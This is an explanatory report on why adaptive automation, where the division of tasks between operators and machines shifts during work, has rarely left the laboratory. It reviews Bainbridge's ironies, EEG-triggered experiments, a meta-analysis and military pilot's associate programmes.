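# Why adaptive automation has rarely moved from the laboratory into service

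## What is adaptive automation, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Adaptive automation changes how a job is divided between a person and a machine while the job is under way. An adaptive cockpit might take over navigation while the pilot deals with an engine fire, and hand it back once the flight is quiet again. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have pursued the idea since the 1970s, mainly in simulators of cockpits, air traffic control rooms and industrial plants. Very few of the systems they built are in routine operational use.

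### The operator who only watches

An automated plant or aircraft still needs someone to monitor it and take over when it isn't running properly. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that monitoring makes people worse at taking over.

Manual skill deteriorates without use, particularly the sense of how hard and when to move a control. After a long spell of monitoring, an operator who could once bring a process smoothly to a new setting may overshoot and set it swinging, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the correction was clumsy. Operators who only monitor also lose track of the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called in by an alarm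 has no time to do this. Trying harder to keep watch does not solve the problem, because vigilance experiments going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display where almost nothing happens effectively for more than about half an hour. Meanwhile, the automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Operators therefore tend to be called on to take over when something is already badly wrong and the job needs more skill than usual, after their own skill has declined.

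Later writers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators are out of the loop when they have lost track of an automated process and are slow to take it over. Much of what they have lost is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next.

The early laboratory evidence for the problem was mixed. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, reviewed the few experiments then available. Wickens and Kessel had found in 1981 that people who controlled a tracking task by hand noticed a sudden change in its behaviour faster than people who only monitored it. Fuld, Liu and Wickens found the reverse in 1987 in a task of assigning customers to queues. The monitors caught more errors, but they were watching a replay of their own earlier work and may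 have benefited from seeing it twice. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that monitoring might impair detection only in continuous control tasks.

Accidents provide a stronger case. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Its airspeed sensors failed in cruise, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, suddenly flying by hand at high altitude, probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The French investigators also described excessive control inputs and a breakdown in crew cooperation, so loss of awareness only partly explains the crash.

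Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that idea was rejected, giving them simulator practice. Adaptive automation extends the first suggestion by having the machine return tasks to operators when they have too little to do and take over tasks when they have too much.

Adaptive automation was also meant to relieve overload, a concern that came mostly from fighter cockpits. Parasuraman and colleagues thought boredom was a smaller danger there than in airliners, because a fighter pilot without automation would be overwhelmed at critical moments. But ordinary automation did not reliably reduce workload. They cite an estimate by McDaniel that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can step in about one second after it fails, while a pilot busy with something else needs several seconds. Some aircraft would be lost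 in that time, so the pilot must keep watching and the automation frees no attention.

### Static, adaptable and adaptive

Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines. Designers have traditionally decided it once, before the system runs, often using a "Fitts list" of what people do better and what machines do better. The list is named after a 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts. In practice, Bainbridge observed, operators got whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Dividing the tasks in advance produces static automation, whose share of the work is fixed by design, though the operator may switch it on or off. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) give the autopilot as an example in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review.

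A designer can instead build in several configurations, each dividing the tasks differently between operator and machine. They usually differ in degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does, from none to all. Automation is adaptable if the operator switches between configurations during operation. A pilot, for example, might raise the degree of automation before a busy approach and lower it in cruise. Automation is adaptive if the system itself switches, in response to the operator, the task or events.

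Adaptable automation requires operators to take an extra action when they are already busiest, and O'Hara and Higgins note that operators sometimes skip such actions to save effort. Adaptive automation removes the need for that action, but a change operators did not ask for can distract or disorient them.

Many authors do not distinguish "adaptive" from "adaptable". Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, credit the distinction to Oppermann in 1994 and then treat both kinds together. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both, counting an operator's command as one more thing that can prompt a change. They therefore apply the word to a control system for General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor in which operators select one of three levels of automation. Here, such a system is called adaptable, and "adaptive" means only that the system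 itself changes the allocation. The difference matters to the question of what has entered service, because an adaptable system does not have to determine when its operator needs help.

Adaptive control is different from adaptive automation. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters as the vehicle or process changes. Feigh and colleagues mention cars whose steering becomes more sensitive at high speed. The car responds differently to the wheel, but the driver is still steering, and no task has passed between person and machine.

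### One pass through the loop

Feigh and colleagues describe an adaptive system as a cycle of collecting data, assessing the situation, selecting a change, carrying it out and later withdrawing it. An experiment in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) illustrates each step. Twelve student air traffic controllers at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse handled simulated traffic while a computer estimated their mental workload from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

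Measurement came first. The computer cut the EEG signal into overlapping two-second slices and threw out those spoiled by movement or other interference. From the rest it took the strength of two rhythms: theta waves at the front of the head, which tend to strengthen as a task gets harder, and alpha waves further back, which tend to weaken. Since brains differ, each student had already worked through three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, from which the software learned how much weight to give each feature of that student's signal. The workload index at time *t* was then

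W(t) = the average, over 30 seconds, of [w₁f₁(t) + w₂f₂(t) + … + b],

where the *f*s are the strengths of the rhythms at particular frequencies and electrodes, the *w*s are the learned weights and *b* is a constant. The 30 seconds were a compromise. A shorter average would follow the controller's state more closely, but it would also turn the help on and off more often.

Next the computer compared the index with an invoking threshold, the value at which the change happens. It set each student's threshold from the same easy and hard samples, at the point that best separated the two. The thresholds sorted about 75% of the calibration data correctly. An index that hovers near its threshold can make a system switch back and forth.

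Above the threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alerts, hid aircraft that would not enter the controller's sector, and highlighted the label of whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. The machine took over sorting and searching, but the student still controlled every aircraft. Feigh and colleagues would class most of this as a change in what is displayed and how, a milder step than handing over a whole task.

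The controller also has to know that the change has happened. In Toulouse the controller could see that the screen had changed, but a filtered display is a poor signal because a missing aircraft does not draw the eye. O'Hara and Higgins treat awareness of the current configuration, and of each shift, as a central requirement for any adaptive interface. Bainbridge had already given the reason, citing a 1977 study by Enstrom and Rouse. Unless people know which tasks the computer is handling, and how, they and the computer have the same trouble as a human team with no clear division of responsibility. Some systems display the change they propose and wait for consent, which keeps the person informed but adds a decision under load.

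The last step is to withdraw the help. The Toulouse system did this, and restored the full display, when the index fell back below the threshold. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have written far less about this step than about the start of the cycle, although unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

The same loop can also give a person more work, to keep them attentive. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested this with 14 professional controllers in a simulated, highly automated version of Munich's airspace. Every five minutes the system checked an EEG estimate of their vigilance. If it had been mostly low, the system handed whole tasks to the controllers, who had to accept incoming aircraft by hand and resolve predicted conflicts that the machine would otherwise have settled. Questions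 about the traffic also appeared on the screen. When vigilance recovered, the machine took the tasks back.

### What can set off a change

The condition that makes a system change configuration is its trigger. Both experiments used operator state, meaning workload, alertness or fatigue as the system estimates it. Parasuraman and colleagues and O'Hara and Higgins describe several alternatives, and between them the literature covers five kinds:

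- Events. Detection of an enemy missile within a critical range starts an aircraft's defences. The Aegis naval combat system worked on a similar principle, with rules that the ship's commander set in advance. In one mode an approaching aircraft caused the system to prepare a missile and a person pressed the fire button; in another the system could fire by itself.
- Performance. The system notices that the operator has missed a needed action, gives a warning, and acts if the operator still does nothing.
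- Operator state. Besides brain signals, researchers have used heart rate, pupil size and eye movements to estimate how loaded or alert a person is.
- Models of the operator. Software predicts from the tasks in hand what the person is trying to do or how busy they must be. Lockheed's Pilot's Associate used such models. It was an associate system, a military aid that infers what the crew intends and adapts displays and tasks to it.
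- Combinations. Abbass and colleagues built a controller's workstation that used both EEG signals and measures of how complicated the traffic was.

The choice of trigger depends mostly on what the designer is prepared to assume. An event trigger is simple and its rules can be written in advance, but using one means assuming that the event overloads everyone, including a pilot who is coping well. Performance triggers respond to the individual, but only after the work has begun to suffer, and someone supervising a highly automated system may do so little that there is hardly any performance to measure. Physiological signals are available continuously, even when the person takes no visible action, but in 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues doubted that the equipment could give clean readings in a noisy cockpit or that pilots would tolerate it. A model needs no such sensors, but it is only as good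 as the theory behind it. Parasuraman and colleagues expected combinations of these methods to offset some of the weaknesses.

### Where the idea came from

In *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013), a history told by several of the people involved, Raja Parasuraman traces adaptive automation to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The engineer William Rouse gave it its modern form when he proposed adaptive allocation in 1976 and, a year later, outlined a scheme that would follow the operator's workload from moment to moment. A 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse used the number of waiting tasks as its measure of workload, with no sensors on the operator. If the operator was controlling by hand, the computer took over decisions when one other task was waiting. If an autopilot was controlling, it took over when three were waiting.

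Rouse recalled in 1988 that when his group first described adaptive automation to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the pilots' comments ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule, and that by 1987 pilots were quite positive but still conservative. Other researchers had meanwhile proposed versions that used physiological signals. A US defence research programme proposed a "biocybernetic" channel between pilot and aircraft in the 1970s, and in 1985 Hancock, Chignell and Loewenthal proposed using body signals to redistribute tasks.

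The field lacked experiments, and the US Navy funded them through a programme called Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits. Parasuraman recalled that the programme began in 1980, but this is probably a slip for 1990, since he places it after the papers of the mid-1980s and the Navy report that set out its basis carries a 1990 contract number. That report, by Parasuraman and colleagues, proposed adaptive automation as a way to keep the benefits of automation in advanced fighters while reducing its drawbacks. They wrote that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the approach in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit, and that design guidelines still rested mostly on "armchair" analysis.

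## What did the laboratory studies show?

The Navy programme and the work that followed it produced the experiments the field had lacked in 1992. Researchers had people use simplified cockpits, drone control stations and radar screens, changed how much of the work was automated during the session, and measured their performance and workload.

What such an experiment can show depends on its comparison group. People with adaptive automation may do better than people working by hand simply because they have help, and static automation might help them just as much. Testing whether changing the allocation adds anything therefore requires a group with static automation. Some experimenters also used yoked controls. A yoked participant receives the same switches at the same moments as a partner in the adaptive group, regardless of the yoked participant's own state. If both groups perform alike, the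 experiment provides no evidence that the trigger contributed anything.

### Giving a task back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) studied the out-of-the-loop problem directly in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. People who were not professional pilots completed three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, doing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. They also had to notice when that automation failed. For the first 40 minutes, all the groups noticed few of the failures. Then, in the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes before the automation resumed it. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Control groups left the task to the automation throughout. Afterwards, both adaptive groups caught significantly more failures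 than before, an improvement that O'Hara and Higgins put at about 66%.

The controls had static automation, which is the right comparison, and catching failures is the operator's job. But the switch happened only once, at a time the experimenters chose. In the group where everybody switched, the system needed no information about the operator, so that half of the result supports Bainbridge's older suggestion of a short period of manual control in every shift as much as it supports adaptive automation. The group that switched only after poor monitoring is closer to adaptive automation as defined here.

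A later experiment, which Mouloua also co-authored, did not reproduce the effect. *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance* (Stader, Leavens and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which sixty people used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program with simplified versions of a pilot's tasks that is used in much of this research. Four groups took the monitoring task back halfway through and a control group did not, and the difference was not significant. The experimenters were mainly comparing two versions of the software on two types of screen, and with at most about fifteen people in each group they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the evidence for the finding that matters most for safety consists of one positive experiment and one null result.

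Handing work back at the wrong moment can also do harm. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, tested this with 31 licensed drivers at a desktop driving simulator. The simulated car kept to 70 km/h, so the drivers only had to steer. Each drive lasted nearly six minutes, and six times during it a beep told them to change a CD in a player beside the screen. An eye tracker checked whether they were looking at the road. In one condition they steered by hand throughout. In the "backup" condition they steered by hand until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, when the automation took over, and they got the wheel back after looking at the road for 4.5 seconds. In the "forced" condition the automation normally steered, but it returned control to drivers who looked away.

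| Median across drivers | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time under automation (overall) | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| The same, counting only manual steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 46.7 | 31.7 | 46.7 |

The forced condition had the best average only because the automation did most of the steering. Once drivers had the wheel, they steered worse than in any other condition. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 3.14 metres from the lane's centre was outside it. The equipment caused part of the poor steering, because the physical wheel did not turn while the automation steered, and the car's steering jumped to the wheel's position when control came back. Of the 31 drivers, 22 preferred the backup condition,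 eight preferred manual driving and one preferred the forced condition.

Backup automation clearly beat manual steering, but the experiment had no static condition, in which the automation steered all the time. The simulated automation kept perfectly to the lane, there was no other traffic, and nothing failed, so static automation would have beaten all three conditions on every measure of steering. An experiment can show an advantage of adaptive over static automation only if the automation has some weakness that the person must cover. The drivers also looked away from the road more in the backup condition than in the other two, which is harmless only as long as the automation takes over every time it is needed.

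Other researchers changed the allocation on a timetable. In an experiment published in 2004, Kaber and Endsley had students track and eliminate moving targets while doing a secondary monitoring task that measured their spare attention. The computer switched between low, intermediate and high automation at preset times. The degree of automation largely determined the students' performance on the main task and their situation awareness. Low automation gave the best performance and intermediate automation the best awareness. The changes of allocation affected workload and the secondary task. O'Hara and Higgins do not count this as adaptive automation, since a timetable does not respond to the operator's state and may withdraw help just as the work gets harder. Another timetabled experiment, by Di Nocera, Camilli and Terenzi in 2007, measured the effect of the switch itself. Students played Tetris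 with and without a projection of where the block would land, and a change in either direction disrupted their play.

### Closing the loop with brain signals

In 1995 Pope, Bogart and Bartolome built a system that used EEG to decide who should do a task. Several groups of researchers later adopted it, usually with the tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, give its engagement index as

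engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta),

where each term is the strength of the brain's rhythms in one frequency band, beta being the fastest of the three and theta the slowest. A high value means that the person is more engaged. The computer works out the index over 20 seconds of signal and updates it every two seconds. When the index departs from the person's own baseline, the computer switches a tracking task between manual and automatic, with the aim of keeping engagement moderate.

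Freeman, Mikulka, Prinzel and Scerbo reported in 1999 that people tracked better by hand when they used this system. Prinzel and colleagues and Freeman's group each repeated the result in 2000. According to Aricò and colleagues, workload also fell in these experiments, both on the EEG indexes and in participants' own ratings. The strongest evidence that the trigger itself helps comes from a more demanding 2003 test, which O'Hara and Higgins describe and credit to Sebok and colleagues. One group of students received help with tracking when their EEG showed rising workload, yoked controls received it on the same schedule, and a third group received it at random. The first group tracked better and reported less workload than the other two.

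Bailey and colleagues ran a similar comparison and did not find the benefit. Forty students each did a 20-minute practice session to establish a baseline, then three 15-minute trials of tracking, fuel management and monitoring automated gauges. Half controlled the switching through their EEG and half were yoked. After excluding four students who could not do the tasks, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in tracking, fuel management, monitoring or workload. The EEG group caught 87% of the gauge failures and the yoked group 77%, but the EEG group was slightly worse at the other two tasks.

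The researchers did find one difference in situation awareness, which they measured by blanking the screen and asking for the current readings. Among students whose questionnaire answers suggested complacency about everyday automation, awareness was poor when the switches were yoked. When their own brain signals drove the switches, they did about as well as the other students. This may be a real benefit for the people who most need it. But it is one interaction among many tests, in a sample they had already divided several ways, so it needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

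Besides brain signals, other candidates include pupil size and heart-rate variability. Hilburn and colleagues used these two measures in a 1997 study of adaptive automation in air traffic control, which Bailey and colleagues cite as evidence that such systems can improve performance.

The Toulouse experiment by Aricò and colleagues was much closer to real work. It tested twelve trainee air traffic controllers on a screen that simplified itself when workload rose. Each trainee handled two 15-minute traffic scenarios, one with the adaptive screen available and one without it. Each scenario had five easy minutes, a five-minute transition and five hard minutes. The system simplified the screen more often in the hard period, as its designers intended (p = 0.04). The EEG workload index rose significantly from the easy period to the hard one only when the adaptive screen was unavailable. Trainees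 also completed their actions faster with the adaptive screen, on a measure that averaged seven reaction times and adjusted for the number of aircraft (p = 0.045).

The trainees rated their workload lower with the adaptive screen, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). These ratings were the independent check on whether the help worked, because the index that triggered it was also the main measure of its success. With twelve people and several p-values just under the usual threshold of 0.05, the evidence is encouraging but weak. The experiment also had no scenario in which the simplified screen stayed on throughout. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent help could have reduced workload too far, but they did not test this.

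A 2007 experiment by Wilson and Russell had the same gap. Participants supervised four simulated drones, and a combination of brain, heart and eye signals triggered help. Performance improved by 50%, but the comparison was with no help at all, and part of the help was slowing the targets down, which gives anyone more time to identify them.

### Adaptive against static automation

Most of the direct comparisons between adaptive and static automation used simulated drones and ground robots operated by students or other non-specialists. O'Hara and Higgins review a series of these studies, and adaptive automation did better in several. In 2009, Parasuraman and co-workers gave participants help in recognising targets, either permanently or only when their detection of changes on a map fell below a set level. The adaptive group noticed more changes than the static group and reported less workload,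 while situation awareness was the same in both. In 2011, Calhoun, Ward and Ruff adjusted the help according to a combined performance score. Participants analysed images better than with static automation, found the work easier and rated their awareness higher. In a 2012 follow-up, participants again worked faster and more accurately, but the differences in workload and awareness were not significant.

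De Visser and Parasuraman (2011) gave participants automated help only when they had many vehicles to control. The help did not improve detection, but it improved situation awareness, self-confidence and trust, and reduced workload. Studies often find that people feel they benefit more from adaptive automation than their scores suggest.

Two related experiments on ground robots had less favourable results. Cosenzo and colleagues in 2010 tied the automation to the number of targets on the display. When the load rose, threat detection suffered less with adaptive than with static automation, but it suffered no more under fully manual control than with adaptive automation. Workload and the ability to notice changes on the map did not differ. In the follow-up, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues in 2011 found that high automation helped whatever the load, and that switching hurt performance when the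 load was high, which is when designers intend adaptive automation to help. The switch gives people one more thing to deal with when they are busiest.

The kind of help also matters. In 2005, Kaber and colleagues gave students in a simulated air traffic task adaptive help with one part of the work at a time. The students did better when it covered gathering information or carrying out actions than when it covered analysis or decisions. In 2013, Taylor and colleagues varied whether the automation relieved the mental demand that was causing the difficulty. Adaptive help beat static help when it relieved that demand, but was much less effective and sometimes increased workload when it did not. O'Hara and Higgins suspect that such mismatches explain some of the contradictory results in other experiments, but those experiments were not designed to show this.

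### The 2025 meta-analysis

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments published between 2000 and 2025 into average effects. The common measure is Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the ordinary spread between people:

g = J × (mean with adaptive automation − mean of the comparison group) / pooled standard deviation.

The factor J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to overestimate the effect size. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.35 puts the average user of adaptive automation above about 64% of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Johnson scores every outcome so that a positive g is an improvement, which for workload means a reduction.

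| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average adaptive user betters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Trust | 0.40 | wider than the others | 66% |

These effects are modest to moderate, which helps to explain why single experiments disagree. An experimenter needs roughly 130 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a g of 0.35. Bailey and colleagues had about 18 in each, so they would have found a significant effect only about one time in five if the real effect were that size. Their null result is therefore compatible with Johnson's average, and so is Stader and colleagues'.

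It is harder to say what the average measures, because Johnson accepted any experiment that compared an adaptive condition with "static automation or manual" work and pooled the two kinds of comparison. An unknown part of each effect is therefore the benefit of having automation at all. Johnson also included systems in which the user does the switching, which are adaptable rather than adaptive in this report's terms. The examples Johnson discusses include Kaber and Endsley's timetabled experiment.

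Workload shows the largest effect but also the greatest uncertainty. O'Hara and Higgins expected adaptive automation to lower workload compared with manual control but raise it compared with static automation, because people have to follow the changes. Several of the drone experiments they reviewed contradict the expected increase over static automation. Johnson does not give the separate average for comparisons with static automation that would settle the matter.

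Other researchers cannot work it out from the paper either. Johnson describes tests of how much the studies differed and whether unpublished null results might be missing, but gives no figures from them. The paper does not list the 35 studies, and its references omit two that the text cites in support of the workload effect. Johnson does report that adaptive support produced better or faster work in about half of the studies, and that effects were largest for systems triggered by operator state and smallest for those triggered by performance, again without numbers.

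The safety figure needs particular care because laboratory studies rarely produce accidents to count and rely instead on indirect measures such as situation awareness scores and responses to simulated failures. The start date of 2000 also excludes the 1996 experiment on automation failures, the only direct test of that kind that O'Hara and Higgins found for their 2020 review.

Loss of skill was one of the first problems Bainbridge raised, but the laboratory studies provide almost no evidence about it. None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their manual skills over the long term. Two had participants do the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and static support, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, because the machine had done the critical parts. Johnson nevertheless concludes that well-designed adaptive automation works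 while "safeguarding skills", which the evidence in the paper does not support.

### From students to professional operators

O'Hara and Higgins were cautious about whether these results would carry over to a nuclear control room. Most of the experiments used desktop versions of complicated systems, with few tasks and simple displays, and most participants were students with little training, who approach problems differently from professionals. A nuclear plant has a crew of experienced operators, supported by engineers and maintenance staff, and its control room has far more alarms, displays and controls than any of the simulations. O'Hara and Higgins also found repeatedly that an experiment could not separate the benefit of adapting from the benefit of automation. Some experiments had no group using static automation for comparison. They also point to a 2012 driving experiment by Dijksterhuis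 and colleagues in which the adaptive system sounded alerts and the non-adaptive one only displayed the car's position in the lane. Drivers kept to the lane better with the alerts, but alerts attract attention whether or not they are adaptive.

Overall, they still concluded that adaptive automation generally improves task performance and, tentatively, that it helps people detect failures. They considered simple experiments a reasonable early stage for finding problems, but thought researchers should follow them with tests on professionals in realistic settings.

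Some experiments have tested professionals. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 qualified US Army aviators on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. They compared ways of displaying and handing over the automation, but all four conditions were adaptive. The results can therefore guide the design of an adaptive system but cannot show whether pilots would do better with one than without.

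Much of the case for adaptive automation depends on a disputed trade-off in automation generally. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 studies and found that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The experiments behind the idea resemble those on adaptive automation. In 2001 Lorenz and colleagues gave students a fault-diagnosis aid that provided no support in 10% of trials, and the students coped best without it if it had only guided their search. Adaptive automation might ease the trade-off by giving operators a high degree of automation when they need it and enough time at lower degrees to stay capable of taking over.

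In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for these trade-offs among expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room, and did not find them. They had already been losing faith in the model by 2018, when they gave a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. In a reply to Kaber, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned whether the existing performance data are suitable at all for design decisions in complex workplaces.

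Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepted that the degree of automation had made no difference in the simulator but denied that this counted against the lumberjack effect. The effect is a trade of better routine work for worse recovery when automation fails, so if more automation brings no routine benefit, there is no trade to observe. The meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, as its researchers have agreed, because few existed at the time. Another defender of the effect blamed the null result on limitations in the simulator study's methods. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the subject in 2024, examined airline accidents closely, and argued that automation failure in real work is more complicated than experimenters have allowed.

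In Bailey and colleagues' adaptive version of the gauge task, a failure meant that a pointer drifted too far without a red warning light coming on. This happened in 10% or 35% of cases, and a single key press corrected it. The crew of Air France 447 faced a rare failure that no single key press could correct. Ten minutes of manual practice may well help people notice a drifting pointer sooner, but nobody has shown that it would help with a failure like the one on Air France 447. The Halden simulator studies don't settle this either, because they varied the degree of automation but did not test a system that changes it in response to the operator.

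## What was built, and how much of it entered service?

By the time the US Navy began funding laboratory experiments, the US Air Force was already paying for adaptive cockpits on a much larger scale. *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition* (Miller and Dorneich, 2006) counts more than 15 major programmes in at least five countries and puts their combined cost at $240 million, which it calls a conservative estimate. Miller had worked on most of these programmes, so this is an insider's history. About two thirds of the money went to two American projects, the Pilot's Associate for fighters and the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters. Engineers on both projects built working associate systems and tested them on simulated combat missions, using a real helicopter for the second.

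### Two associates for combat pilots

The Pilot's Associate began in 1985 or early 1986 as a joint project of the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received about $40 million to develop a version for single-seat fighters. DARPA wanted to advance expert systems (programs that reason from stored knowledge), and in particular to make several of them cooperate in real time. The Air Force wanted to know whether such programs could make fighters built after 1995 more effective and more likely to survive.

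The associate had two programs that assessed the situation, two that planned and one that ran the pilot's interface. All five worked from a shared description of the mission, the aircraft and the pilot. Physiological sensors were not yet good enough to be much use in a cockpit, so the associate deduced the pilot's intentions from the mission plan and what the aircraft could do. It could then suggest an action, rearrange the displays or, if the pilot had authorised it, operate some of the equipment itself. By 1991 both companies had completed a full mission in a simulator.

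It is uncertain whether any of this reached a fighter in service. Miller and Dorneich wrote in 2006 that the F-22 Raptor was incorporating associate technology, but their only source is a 2004 web page by ISX Corporation, which listed the Pilot's Associate among its own projects. Even if the claim is right, it does not show that an adaptive cockpit entered service, because a fighter can reuse software that plans routes or combines sensor readings without ever taking a task from the pilot.

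The Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate went further. The aircraft was an attack and scout helicopter with a crew of two. The programme cost nearly $80 million and for much of its life was the Army's largest research and development project. McDonnell Douglas won the contract and merged with Boeing soon afterwards. Miller and Dorneich date the award to 1995, but the contract number is from 1993 and reports from the time describe six years of work.

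*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller and Hannen, 1999) describes how the system worked. Miller had helped to develop it at Honeywell and Hannen at Boeing. Its core software, the Cognitive Decision Aiding System, held a model of every task the crew could perform and the alternative ways of performing it. The planned mission was entered into the model before take-off. During the flight, the software used the pilots' actions and outside events to mark tasks as active, expected or complete.

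If the sensors detected an unexpected enemy on the way to the target, the software activated a task called "Actions on Contact". Sensors could miss small-arms fire, so the software also monitored the crew, and inferred that they were being shot at if they began to manoeuvre evasively, swing their weapons round and make certain radio calls. It then chose who should do each task from arrangements the pilots had approved in advance. For the report that crews send after meeting an enemy, for example, the pilots might have approved three: the copilot could do it alone, the automation could prepare it for the copilot's approval, or the automation could handle it without asking. The software estimated how much work each arrangement would leave for the crew, and kept looking for a better one if it had time. It also changed the screens, for instance by replacing navigation symbols with threat symbols,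 or by bringing up the weapons page once the crew seemed to have decided to attack. Four small lit buttons showed each pilot the software's estimate of the mission phase and of everyone's most important task, and the pilot could press a button to correct it.

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tested the system in Boeing's full mission simulator in Mesa, Arizona. They averaged about 11 hours of simulator training and 14 hours in the classroom. Each crew then flew shorter scenarios and four realistic missions of 60 to 90 minutes, two with the associate and two without. The comparison was stricter than in many of the laboratory experiments, because the crews had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment on every flight, and only the software that tied the equipment together differed.

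The pilots rated their workload at 46 out of 100 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. They also rated themselves more effective with it, by a little over half a point on a five-point scale. They said the software sometimes assumed they meant to respond to a threat when they intended to fly past it, but was almost always predictable. All eight left every display function on, though they could have switched any of them off. These are opinions from a small group, and measurements of the crews' performance were still being analysed when Miller and Hannen wrote.

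The simulation also lacked task allocation, and it estimated crew intent only for "Actions on Contact", because the developers did not have the time and money to implement more. The crews therefore tested software that rearranged their displays. The trial is good evidence that pilots will accept an adaptive display, but it provides no evidence about whether they will accept a machine that takes over tasks and hands them back.

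Miller and Dorneich's account of the associate programmes suggests why such gaps appeared. Different companies in different places built the components, and there was usually a temptation to let each team work alone and integrate everything at the end, which rarely worked. The user interface took 5% or less of the effort, although every fault elsewhere in the system reached the pilot through it. Developers often talked about software that would learn each pilot's habits, but few had the money to build it. Pilots often refused to use an associate in realistic conditions unless they could override it, so the teams spent much of their effort on keeping the pilot in charge.

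The helicopter first flew with the system in October 1998. Boeing (1999) showed it to reporters at the Army's Yuma Proving Ground the following July, when it had logged more than 90 flight hours and had about 50 still to come. Miller and Dorneich instead give "over 90 flight tests", which may also be right, since Lopez, writing in *Flight International* after the contract ended, reports more than 91 sorties during the two months at Yuma. Either way, this trial was much more demanding than any of the laboratory experiments. In its announcement, Boeing described the technology as still in development and needing more tests before the Army could field it.

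### From the test Apache to the service Apache

At the end of the contract, according to Lopez, the Army's programme manager said that the Apache office had embraced the system and planned to fit it to helicopters rebuilt under a third production contract. The Army wanted to begin installing it on 218 older Apaches in 2007. It was also considering the system for the Comanche, a scout helicopter then in development, and for a command version of the Black Hawk.

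A variant already had a place in the Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle, which Boeing was developing with DARPA. Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* describes the Army and Boeing handing over the results as the helicopter work finished. Lopez explains that the associate would run in the ground station, where the operator would use it to plan routes and carry out the mission. Boeing thought that related software might later go into the aircraft itself, so that it could react immediately to a missile launch. This was a transfer from one development programme to another. It also changed the technology's purpose from relieving a pilot to replacing one, because the onboard software would let an unmanned aircraft dodge a missile by itself.

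The Army put descendants of the system on helicopters again. Moreland, Ennis and colleagues (2007), in *Hunter standoff killer team (HSKT) ground and flight test results*, report on two of them, the Warfighter's Associate on an Apache and the Mobile Commander's Associate on a Black Hawk. The programme linked the crews of both helicopters with an unmanned aircraft to keep the crews better informed about their surroundings. Miller and Dorneich describe this work as a direct descendant of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

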